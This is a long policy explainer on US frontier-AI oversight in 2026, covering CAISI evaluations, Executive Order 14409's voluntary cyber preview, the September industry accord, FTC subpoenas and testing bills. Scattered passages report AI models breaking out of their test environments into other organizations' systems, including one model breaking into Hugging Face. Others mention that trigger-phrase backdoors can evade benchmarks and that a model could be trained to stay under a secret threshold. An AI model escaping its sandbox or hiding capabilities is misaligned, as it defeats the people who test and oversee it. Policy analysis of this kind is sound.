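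The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in a November report that Chinese models' behavior and security properties can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. A backdoor that activates only when a particular phrase appears in a prompt could easily go undetected through thousands of benchmark questions. Tests of American models have the same limitation, but CAISI can at least ask an American developer how it trained its models.

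Testing for biological risk is different, because a model's correct answers don't show that a novice could do the laboratory work. CAISI is seeking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", which generally means how much better people perform a task with AI than without it. Uplift studies are closer to what officials want to know, but they need human volunteers and take much longer than running a benchmark, so a developer might release a new model before the study of its last one is complete.

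The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) argues that frontier AI is exposing the limits of today's testing systems. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report offers some support for this, because four models scored above 95% on one mathematics test, which leaves almost no room to tell them apart.

### The evaluations nobody has seen

By May 2026, CAISI had completed "more than 40" evaluations, according to NIST, including tests of advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST's announcement does not define an evaluation, and several may concern the same model. Still, the published reports cover only a small share of them. The AI Safety Institute and UK AISI published a joint test of an American model before its release in late 2024, but CAISI's detailed public reports since then have been about Chinese models.

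In June 2026, Trump officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the new executive order on frontier models, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarized by Gizmodo. The officials were reportedly worried that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The NSA's classified cyber tests come from the same executive order.

Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected. In a letter published in the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he argued that open findings help other researchers and warn businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. He asked officials to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". The reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 followed in July, so any pause on evaluations of Chinese models was short. (The GLM-5.2 report has the date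 8 July but gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so CAISI was apparently still working on it then.)

Some secrecy is easy to defend, because a detailed account of how testers got a model to help with an attack would guide attackers, and developers would share less if CAISI published their unreleased work. But these reasons don't justify withholding every score. The GLM-5.2 report includes results for Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability had worried officials, and the numbers alone are of little use to a hacker. CAISI could probably publish a similar page about each American model after its release. Without one, the public has to trust the developers' accounts of what the government found.

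Those accounts show that the testing has changed at least some products. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. Anthropic reported the same month that testing by CAISI and UK AISI had led it to redesign some of its safeguards. Both companies had an interest in making the cooperation look productive, but their claims about repairs are specific, and CAISI could have contradicted them.

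No CAISI evaluation is publicly known to have delayed a release, though a developer may have postponed one after hearing from CAISI and not disclosed it. Anthropic initially limited Mythos to a small group of organizations, but that was the company's decision. The temporary export control on foreigners' use of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 reportedly followed warnings from Anthropic's partners. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) calls the control "chaotic".

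### The British institute

UK AISI also has no power to block a release and depends on companies for early access. It publishes more than CAISI does about American models, including reports on the cyber abilities of named ones. Its December 2025 trends report summarized two years of tests on more than 30 models, most of them unnamed. This gives the public a sense of how fast risks are growing without exposing any one company.

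The British institute also publishes Inspect, the software in which CAISI runs many of its evaluations, so other researchers can repeat the public parts of CAISI's work. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) reports that the British institute published technical guidance in October 2026 on gaps in how developers test models during training. Both institutes belong to an international network that the American one founded in November 2024. Its members have agreed on good practices for automated tests but still have open questions, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*.

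## What does the 2026 executive order ask developers to do before release?

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, asks developers to let the government try out models with strong hacking abilities before other outsiders get them. The preview can last up to 30 days, and developers can decline. Officials finished a more detailed framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, so most public information about the review comes from the order itself.

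### From Mythos to the June order

The administration had never opposed testing as such, and CAISI was already examining unreleased models by agreement with their developers. Anthropic's Mythos model made testing urgent. In April, Anthropic offered the model only to a limited group of organizations, to find and fix software flaws. The company said Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Mythos was also the first model to beat the UK AI Security Institute's small, weakly defended practice network, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

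The same ability helps defenders repair software and attackers break into it, so it matters a great deal who gets such a model first. The government runs a lot of old software, so it had an interest in getting access early. Anthropic had briefed officials before its announcement, but nothing required the next developer to do the same.

Early access also didn't look much like regulation, which made it easier for this administration to accept. In the order's opening section, Trump takes credit for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" on developers, then writes that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations".

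An earlier draft had a 90-day window, which is a long time in an industry where Anthropic released three versions of its Opus model in about half a year. The White House planned a signing ceremony for 21 May but abruptly cancelled it after David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, intervened. Sacks reportedly warned Trump about what a voluntary review could turn into. The order Trump signed twelve days later has a 30-day limit and a sentence ruling out mandatory licensing. Sacks may have prompted both changes, but the drafters may have made either one before he intervened.

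### What the text says

Section 3 of the order covers the review. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to produce a test and a framework.

The test is a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. A model that passes a threshold is a "covered frontier model". The order doesn't define advanced cyber capabilities or indicate where the threshold should be. Agencies are to share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company might learn that its model is covered but not why.

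The NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The phrase follows a sentence about setting the threshold, so it could mean that the director sets the threshold, classifies individual models, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a critique of the order, takes it to mean both.

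Under the framework, a developer can do three things:

- ask the government whether a model still in development is a covered frontier model;
- let the government use a covered model for as long as 30 days, ending on the date when the developer plans to share it with "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose the trusted partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

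The access comes with conditions that protect the developer, covering confidentiality, insider threats and intellectual property. They also include "use" requirements, which may let a developer limit what officials do with the model during the preview. Such limits could be important because the order doesn't specify what the access is for. The NSA could use the 30 days to test a model or to look for security holes in American or foreign networks.

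Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This addresses the concern that the section could lead to mandatory regulation, but the disclaimer covers only section 3. Congress could still pass a licensing law, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other statutes, such as the export controls the administration used on an Anthropic model in June.

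Biden's reporting duty was compulsory but asked only for information. Trump's order asks for the model itself and compels nothing.

To help get software flaws fixed, section 2 gave the Treasury secretary 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with the NSA, CISA, and any AI companies and critical infrastructure operators that volunteer to join. The clearinghouse coordinates the search for flaws so that teams don't scan the same program unnecessarily. It also checks whether reported flaws are real and helps decide which patches should go out first. This is sensible because an AI model can produce hundreds of reports in the time a human expert needs for one, and many widely used programs depend on a handful of volunteers who couldn't read them all.

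Section 2 also tells CISA to help smaller organizations, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". The order provides no new money for this, but it asks OMB to check whether existing grant programs could support developers of AI tools that detect vulnerabilities.

### Thirty days before what?

Under the order, the government gets a model up to 30 days before its planned release to *trusted partners*. The order sets no minimum or maximum time between that date and the public release. Many accounts mistakenly say that the 30 days come before the public release. Goryachev (2026) makes this mistake in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, and the summary of CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) likewise describes previews before models "are released to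 the public".

Suppose a company is training a model called Wren, and its own tests suggest that Wren is good at breaking into web browsers. The threshold is classified, so the company can't compare its results with it and asks the government. The NSA runs its tests, and the director decides that Wren is covered. The order sets no deadline for that decision, and a company in a hurry could go ahead without an answer.

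The company plans to give Wren to trusted partners on 1 March 2027, so the government can have it from 30 January. The NSA might use the time to find out what else Wren can do, while CISA searches civilian agencies' systems for the kinds of flaws Wren is good at finding.

Meanwhile, the company and the government choose the partners together. The company might want its biggest customers and a browser maker, while the government might prefer a power company and a bank. The order says only that they "collaborate" and provides no way to settle a disagreement. In principle, the company has the stronger position because it owns the model and can leave the framework at any time.

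On 1 March the partners start work. One of them finds a flaw in software that controls pumps at water treatment plants and reports it to the clearinghouse, which confirms the flaw and works with the software's maker on a patch. Water utilities can be slow to install patches, so they need as much time as possible before Wren becomes generally available, but the order doesn't guarantee them any.

The company releases Wren to the public on 1 May, 91 days after the government first got it. Under the mistaken reading, the government would have had to wait until 1 April, a month after the partners got the model.

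Suppose that on the twentieth day of the preview the NSA discovers that Wren can take over a well-defended network on its own. The agency can tell the company and ask for a delay, but nothing in the order lets it stop the release if the company refuses.

The order assumes that a developer will release a model in stages, as Anthropic did with Mythos. If a developer releases a model straight to the public, without giving it to trusted partners first, there is no date to count back from. The order doesn't specify that the government should still get its preview before the public release, but that is the sensible reading, and the framework may well include it.

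### What became of the framework

In early July, officials were negotiating voluntary release standards with AI companies, according to a Financial Times report summarized in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026). Near the end of the month, basic questions remained open about the review process, the definition of a frontier model, and whether the arrangement was really voluntary, according to *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026).

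The White House met its deadline of 1 August. Two days later, an official confirmed to CBS News that the framework was final and that companies would attend a meeting about it the next day, but did not describe its contents. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. Although the framework itself is unclassified, the White House would not release it, name everyone who had seen it or say when companies would begin using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026).

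CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. The Federation of American Scientists based its 9 October critique on the order's wording, which suggests that the framework had not been published by then.

It is also unclear which developers take part, because no official list of participants accompanied the announcement. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft, and Goryachev adds Meta to the companies that met officials in August, but neither reviewing a draft nor attending a meeting commits a company to anything.

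Google's release of its Gemini 4 Argon model that autumn looks like what the order describes. *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that trusted cyber defenders got access first, with paying customers to follow and no date for a general launch. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers a trusted-access program called Fairwind and testing by independent outsiders. The resemblance is weak evidence that Google was following the framework, because Anthropic had released Mythos in much the same way before the order existed, and a company with a model that is good at hacking has its own reasons to start with people it trusts.

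### The September accord

The companies made a broader set of promises in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, the same day Trump ordered agencies to call AI "super intelligence". Trump signed the accord with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, isn't among the signers.

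The document is two pages long, including a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and its alignment (roughly, whether it does what its developer intends) during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from breaking into systems in unintended ways.
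2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that repairs happen.

The line about breaking into systems was clearly a response to recent disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta that their models had reached beyond their test environments, in some cases into other organizations' computers.

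The companies also promised to meet regularly to agree on safety standards. The accord leaves room for later regulation: "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Associated Press, 2026).

| | Executive Order 14409 | September accord |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Cyber only | Cyber, biological, chemical and alignment |
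| Who checks | NSA and other agencies | Company staff, an outside auditor and a board committee |
| Government preview | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | None promised |
| Penalty for not taking part | None | None |

The accord has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". He may have meant the Super Intelligence Force, which he announced five days later. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump also told reporters it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex. Four months earlier, however, he had ordered the NSA to build a test for doing roughly that.

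Zuckerberg and Amodei both signed the accord, but Zuckerberg called it "a start", and Amodei said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the accord in many ways a positive step toward self-regulation but says it leaves questions open. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center disagrees with the whole approach. He told NPR, in remarks that Duball quotes, that only "robust legal liability, regulation" and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

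In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026) calls the third layer a "giant loophole" and asks who audits the auditors. Her company sells AI assessments, so she would gain from stricter rules about who may do them, but it's a good question. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress created a board to inspect the firms that audit public companies. AI auditors have no such inspector, so a developer could choose an auditor that is cheap, friendly or unqualified and still keep its promise.

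The internal layers depend on managers listening to staff. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models, raised months before one of the models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A board committee that heard such warnings directly might have acted on them, which is probably the best argument for the fourth layer, provided that the warnings reach the committee before a manager softens them.

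### Objections to the order's review

Keeping the tests secret is easy to defend, because a developer that knew them could train a model to stay under the threshold. Keeping the threshold secret is harder to justify, because developers can't know in advance whether their models are covered, though the NSA may be happy for them to ask about every strong model. There is no obvious security reason to hide an unclassified framework. Officials could redact sensitive details and still publish how long the NSA has to decide, what it may do with a model, and what happens when a company disagrees.

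The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. If the director set the threshold too high, a dangerous model would be released without a preview, and nobody outside could notice the mistake because the threshold and the model's score are both secret. The required consultation with CISA and the White House helps a little, but both belong to the same administration, and the director doesn't have to take their advice.

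As a remedy, the federation proposes that the Pentagon bring in federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as third-party assessors. These centers already have secure buildings and staff who understand both AI and hacking. They depend on money from the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, rather than from developers. They would be quite good at catching technical errors but less good at telling an important customer that it had set the wrong standard.

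The government also hasn't published criteria for choosing trusted partners, even though early access is valuable. A bank that can repair its systems two months before its rivals has an advantage, and a security company could win customers by advertising its access. Officials could also use the list to reward friends. The federation wants NIST to publish criteria based on what an organization does. This seems like an easy improvement, since attackers would learn nothing new from a rule such as "operates a regional power grid".

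Another criticism is that the review covers only cyber risks. A model could be mediocre at hacking but very helpful to someone growing a dangerous virus, and it wouldn't meet the NSA's threshold. CAISI also tests for biological and chemical risks, but under separate agreements. The administration has a decent reason for treating cyber risks differently, because defenders can act on what they learn from a preview. They can patch a browser in 30 days, but nobody can make people immune to a virus that quickly. The useful responses to biological risks are mostly to improve the model's safeguards or not release it, and the order provides for neither.

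The most basic objection is that the government can't stop a release. Voluntary review works best with careful companies, which would probably have warned the government anyway, and worst with a reckless company that never asks for an assessment. It also does little about foreign developers such as Moonshot, which had no reason to give the NSA a preview of Kimi K3.

Still, the voluntary approach has several advantages. Trump's officials had a framework within 60 days, while a regulation would have needed a statute behind it and could have taken years. The agencies can also change a voluntary test quickly when models improve. A licensing system might favor the largest companies, which can afford lawyers and withstand delays. Developers may tell the government more if the information can't lead directly to a ban.

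The argument about candor is the most interesting of these because it is a claim about how companies behave, and events in December tested it in some way.

### The cryptography disclosures

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the companies say they told the US government first. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public and say the newer US "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers, are not affected. Both companies now plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than planned before.

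The NSA had already urged operators of the most sensitive American networks on 2 December to "immediately accelerate" the same switch, and the government had also briefed its allies. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, but also saw no immediate threat.

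So far, this is what supporters of voluntary cooperation would hope for. Two fierce competitors took a valuable secret to the government before telling their customers or the public, and officials had time to warn the people who most needed to know. Both companies also had selfish reasons to be careful, since their own systems rely on the same cryptography and a leak would have been disastrous. A regulator could hardly have demanded the information sooner, because nobody knew it existed.

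The NSA then asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to a New York Times report summarized in Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). In their joint statement, the companies don't announce a pause, but say they have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks. They may have agreed to more in private. If they didn't, the NSA got the information it needed without getting the companies to do all it asked, which is about what one should expect when compliance is voluntary.

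It isn't obvious that the NSA should have got its way. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) for careful disclosure but against slowing research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. The NSA also has mixed interests. It protects American networks but also reads foreign communications, and a weakness that only the NSA and two companies understand would be extremely useful for that. Its warning of 2 December suggests that it took its defensive role seriously, at least for the government's own networks.

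The order's review seems to have played little part in this. Neither company was about to give its model to trusted partners, so there was no date from which to count back the 30-day preview. The models had become dangerous to existing cryptography while still inside the companies, and a developer that doesn't release such a model won't reach the stage at which the order asks for access. The clearinghouse isn't a good fit either, because it coordinates patches for flawed programs, whereas a weak algorithm can be in browsers, bank systems and old devices all over the world, and their owners have to replace it in each one.

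## Can contracts and existing powers take the place of an AI law?

Contracts and existing powers can partly replace an AI law. The government can make testing or incident reports a condition of selling AI to its agencies, and the FTC can act against companies that mislead or harm consumers. But federal purchases are a small part of the AI market, and contract terms don't apply to models the government doesn't buy.

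### How a buyer can regulate

Congress has already used federal purchasing to change one kind of technology. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires agencies to buy software and devices that people with disabilities can use. The procurement law scholar Tillipman explains in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (2026) that vendors found it cheaper to make every copy accessible than to maintain separate federal and commercial versions. Other large customers then started asking for the same accessibility documentation.

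She thinks something similar could happen to the voluntary previews in Executive Order 14409. An agency could start by scoring bidders higher for taking part. Once most serious bidders did so, it could refuse to consider the rest. FedRAMP, the government's security review for cloud services, developed in much the same way. It began as OMB guidance, became a practical necessity for selling to agencies, and ended up in a statute. Contractors would also pass the requirement on to their suppliers, so a developer could face it without signing a federal contract.

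The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that voluntary frameworks with broad participation tend to "harden into de facto standards of care". That could matter in a negligence lawsuit, where a court may ask what careful companies normally do.

The comparison with Section 508 fits some AI terms better than others. If a vendor can meet a term with a separate system prompt or usage policy for the government, the public's version needn't change. But developers usually sell the same underlying model to everyone, so if government testing leads a developer to fix a flaw, private customers benefit too.

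Contract terms can also be quick to write. GSA went from its first draft clause to one in force in a little over seven months. But the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification for contractors, which grew out of a 2010 executive order, only began appearing as a contract requirement in November 2025, partly because industry fought it for years.

### The government's share of the market

Brookings' *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* puts federal AI obligations, meaning money that agencies have committed to spend, at $7.2 billion in 2026, up from $355 million in 2024. It cites a forecast of $2.5 trillion for AI spending worldwide in 2026, which makes the federal share about 0.3%. More than half of the worldwide total is infrastructure, but if only AI services and software are counted, the share is about 0.7%.

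These figures are rough. According to Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026*, the researchers looked for contracts with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the description, so they would miss a software contract that includes a chatbot without mentioning it. (Brookings also gives the rise in obligations as 966%, though its dollar figures imply about twice that.)

The Pentagon held 98.9% of the potential value of federal AI contracts, or $90.7 billion, according to IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026*. All the other agencies combined held about $1 billion, so on these numbers no civilian agency has comparable buying power. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) argues that the Pentagon's requirements can become de facto rules outside the military.

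Even the Pentagon is a small customer for Anthropic. *Anthropic Nears $20 Billion Revenue Run Rate Amid Pentagon Feud* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports that the company's revenue was running at more than $19 billion a year during their dispute, so their two-year, $200 million agreement was worth at most about 0.5% of Anthropic's annual revenue. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, or $200 million roughly every 26 hours.

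The Pentagon matters more to Anthropic than the agreement alone suggests, because the military also used Claude through contractors such as Palantir. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, told a court that hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue tied to Pentagon work alone were at risk, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. But even $900 million would be only about 3% of Anthropic's combined revenue for the second and third quarters.

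Anthropic could therefore afford to lose the Pentagon's business. It feared larger losses if Trump's ban and Hegseth's post drove other customers away, but Judge Lin has since struck down both.

Still, the main chatbot companies sold to agencies for a dollar or less, which suggests they want federal customers for reasons besides revenue.

### What contracts don't reach

Any vendor can avoid a contract term by giving up the sale. This is a serious weakness in a safety rule, because a company that tests poorly may be the first to do so. Chinese developers such as Moonshot don't depend on federal agencies as customers.

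A purchasing rule can also apply too late to prevent harm. Several of the 2026 incidents in which AI models broke into outside systems involved models that were not yet for sale. An agency could ask its vendors to report such incidents, but that would be a condition on how a company runs its laboratory, which is legally harder to defend than a condition on the product.

Some of the most important deals fall outside the standard clauses. Tillipman's *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) notes that Anthropic's $200 million agreement was an "other transaction", which the FAR doesn't govern and whose terms the two sides negotiate themselves. The FAR does apply to ordinary commercial products, but Lawfare explains that it generally steers agencies toward the seller's customary terms. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) calls this commercial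 route the most common way for agencies to buy AI.

Contracts also give outsiders little protection. If the Pentagon broke its promise to OpenAI not to monitor Americans, the people monitored would normally have no right to sue under the contract. OpenAI could complain, but Tillipman notes that a contractor's remedy is usually money, paid months or years later. She calls regulation by contract "flexible yet profoundly inadequate".

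Finally, the next president can rescind the executive orders behind these terms, and OMB and GSA can replace their own rules. Judging by FedRAMP, technical requirements can outlast the administration that wrote them. The "woke AI" terms seem much less likely to last, since they reflect one side of a partisan argument.

### The vaccine cases

The president's general power to set contract terms comes from the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949. The act is meant to provide an "economical and efficient" procurement system, and it lets the president prescribe policies he considers necessary to carry it out. Courts long read this power broadly. In 1979, for example, the D.C. Circuit let Jimmy Carter require contractors to follow wage and price guidelines because it found the requirement closely enough connected to cheaper procurement.

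Joe Biden tested the limits of presidential power over contractors in September 2021, when he ordered them to have their employees vaccinated against COVID-19. The government argued that healthy workers miss fewer days, so they finish federal work sooner and at lower cost. The appeals courts for the Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits all upheld orders blocking the mandate. The judges worried that a president could use the government's theory to justify almost any rule about workers' health.

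The Ninth Circuit disagreed and upheld the mandate in April 2023. Biden withdrew the mandate the next month, the Ninth Circuit then vacated its ruling as moot, and the Supreme Court never settled the question. In February 2025, the Fifth Circuit upheld a minimum wage for contractors' employees under the same act, which also shows that the power is still broad.

For AI, much depends on whether a condition concerns what the government is buying. Requiring tests of the LLM that will read benefit claims is easy to justify as a way to get a product that works, but requiring a vendor to test every model it builds, including those it never sells to agencies, looks more like the vaccine mandate. The government could argue that a developer whose other models cause disasters is an unreliable supplier, but several courts have been skeptical of such indirect arguments.

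Trump has already done some of this for national security. In June 2026 he issued a memorandum, NSPM-11, that tells defense and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where lawful, with companies whose pattern of conduct is inconsistent with its AI policies. Courts may allow the president more freedom in national security purchasing than in civilian purchasing, but the phrase "where lawful" doesn't specify the limits.

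### Speech outside the contract

The First Amendment also limits what the government can demand as a buyer. Congress had required that groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS abroad adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected that condition because it reached the groups' speech outside the funded program. By contrast, the Court had ruled in 1991 that the government could stop doctors in a federally funded program from discussing abortion there as a method of family planning, since they remained free to do so elsewhere.

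Those cases were about grants, and courts might treat purchases somewhat differently. They also haven't settled how far a model's output counts as its developer's speech. But the distinction carries over naturally to the neutrality requirement, which is legally safest when it covers only the chatbot an agency buys.

A testing requirement would probably survive a legal challenge more easily than an ideological one, because a hacking test has less to do with expression. Lawsuits over the administration's ban on diversity programs at contractors may clarify the rule before any AI case does. Tillipman describes them as disputes about what the government can require as a condition of doing federal business.

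### The FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic

The FTC can investigate a company without buying anything from it. On 30 September 2026, the agency confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers, according to *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (Associated Press, 2026). Technology leaders had signed the voluntary safety accord at the White House one day earlier, according to *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026).

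On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, covering security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas the next day to CBS News, which reported that the investigation had begun that summer (CBS News, 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and the spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received such demands too, but didn't name them (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

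The investigation rests on the FTC's power over "unfair or deceptive" practices, which applies in most sectors of the economy. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh.

The FTC could bring a straightforward deception case against a company that advertised its model as secure while hiding evidence that it wasn't. A case over a model that breaks into another company's computers would be harder, because the victim isn't the one who read the advertisements. The FTC would probably have to argue unfairness and show an injury to consumers, such as the exposure of their personal data. It has used this theory for years against companies with poor data security.

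The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of this general ban, but it can obtain an order lasting up to twenty years and seek penalties if the company breaks it. Orders in data security cases have often required regular outside assessments. The FTC could seek similar requirements for model testing, and so impose on individual companies much of what Congress hasn't required by law.

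The FTC's investigation also includes METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models (Capelouto and Gold, 2026, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*). The FTC has limited power over nonprofits, but it can demand evidence from anyone who may have it, so METR may be more of a witness than a target.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic immediately responded when the Associated Press asked about the investigation. OpenAI's promise to engage "constructively" with the FTC dates from a 2025 study of chatbots and children. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models, and said it expects the government to keep scrutinizing it disproportionately. Companies list every plausible risk in a prospectus, partly to avoid lawsuits, so these warnings aren't predictions. There is also little evidence that the FTC has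 singled Anthropic out, because OpenAI received a subpoena too.

The investigation shows that the administration's deregulation has mostly targeted AI-specific rules and left general law in place. To carry out the AI Action Plan, the FTC released the writing-tool company Rytr from its settlement in December 2025. Less than a year later, it demanded safety records from two leading developers. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has echoed the view that companies shouldn't release unsafe AI systems. In principle, that standard would require more of them than Biden's reporting duty did.

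Ferguson also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, which in October told the whole industry to report and fix incidents immediately. The Force warned that "failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Congress has not given the Force power by law to require such reports, but Ferguson's agency can subpoena a company that does not report.

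Companies might reasonably prefer a statute to this, because a published rule would at least let them know in advance what they had to do. Fortune (2026) quoted a critic of the government's June 2026 action against Anthropic, who said that regulating in reaction to events has a "chilling effect" on research. OpenAI, for example, might hesitate to release a model if a sudden order could cost it billions.

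### Bills for compulsory testing

The most direct proposal is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. It would set up a testing program at the Energy Department for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold Biden had used for reporting requirements. Developers would have to take part and hand over information on request, including a model's weights. A developer that deployed a model without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

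The bill would close the main gap in Trump's voluntary review, because a developer couldn't skip the tests and still release the model. It would also cover companies that sell nothing to the government. Its fixed threshold is a weakness, since a developer might build a dangerous model with less computing power. Giving officials access to weights would also add another place where a spy could steal them.

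The House draft of June 2026 would impose disclosure duties in exchange for limits on state laws, while Sanders and Casar's bill would ban superintelligence. The House Science Committee's bill would give CAISI a basis in statute, which would make the office harder to abolish but would not require developers to use it.

### Legislation or continued voluntary practice?

Tillipman argues that Congress and the courts need to settle questions such as domestic surveillance and lethal targeting. She would also make CAISI responsible for the public standards for testing frontier models, with the NSA contributing classified information, and let accredited outsiders do some of the testing. Developers and courts could then see the standards without learning the test questions.

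Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic's red lines are no substitute for public law* warns that private limits reduce the pressure for legislation. If the Pentagon had quietly accepted Anthropic's terms, few people would have known that their protection from AI surveillance depended on one company's preferences. The article adds that shareholders may object to expensive principles once Anthropic is publicly traded. This second point is less convincing, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors can weigh other goals against profit, and Mowshowitz expects its founders to keep control.

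Competition is another argument for a statute. Amodei said in September that the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, but Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic won't slow down by itself. A company that takes precautions its competitors skip may lose customers to them, whereas a law can require the same precautions of every company.

On the other side, Vice President Vance would rather work with AI companies than regulate them, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said the June order "gets the balance right". Londono of the Cato Institute sees promise in self-regulation. A voluntary test is also quicker to change and easier on small companies. These are good reasons to keep technical details out of a statute, but weaker reasons to let a developer skip testing altogether.

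### What the next Congress can do

Even with control of both chambers, Democrats can't pass an AI law by themselves. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take 290 representatives and 67 senators if everybody votes, so Democrats would need many Republican votes.

Congress can do some things without Trump's signature. Committees can hold hearings, subpoena the unpublished framework for frontier models, and ask what CAISI found in its tests of American models. The Senate can also refuse to confirm nominees until it gets answers.

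Congress's best chance of making testing compulsory may be to attach the requirement to a bill that Trump wants or can't easily block, such as the annual defense bill. The National AI Initiative Act became law this way. It was part of the defense bill that Trump vetoed in December 2020 for reasons unrelated to AI, and Congress overrode the veto on 1 January 2021.

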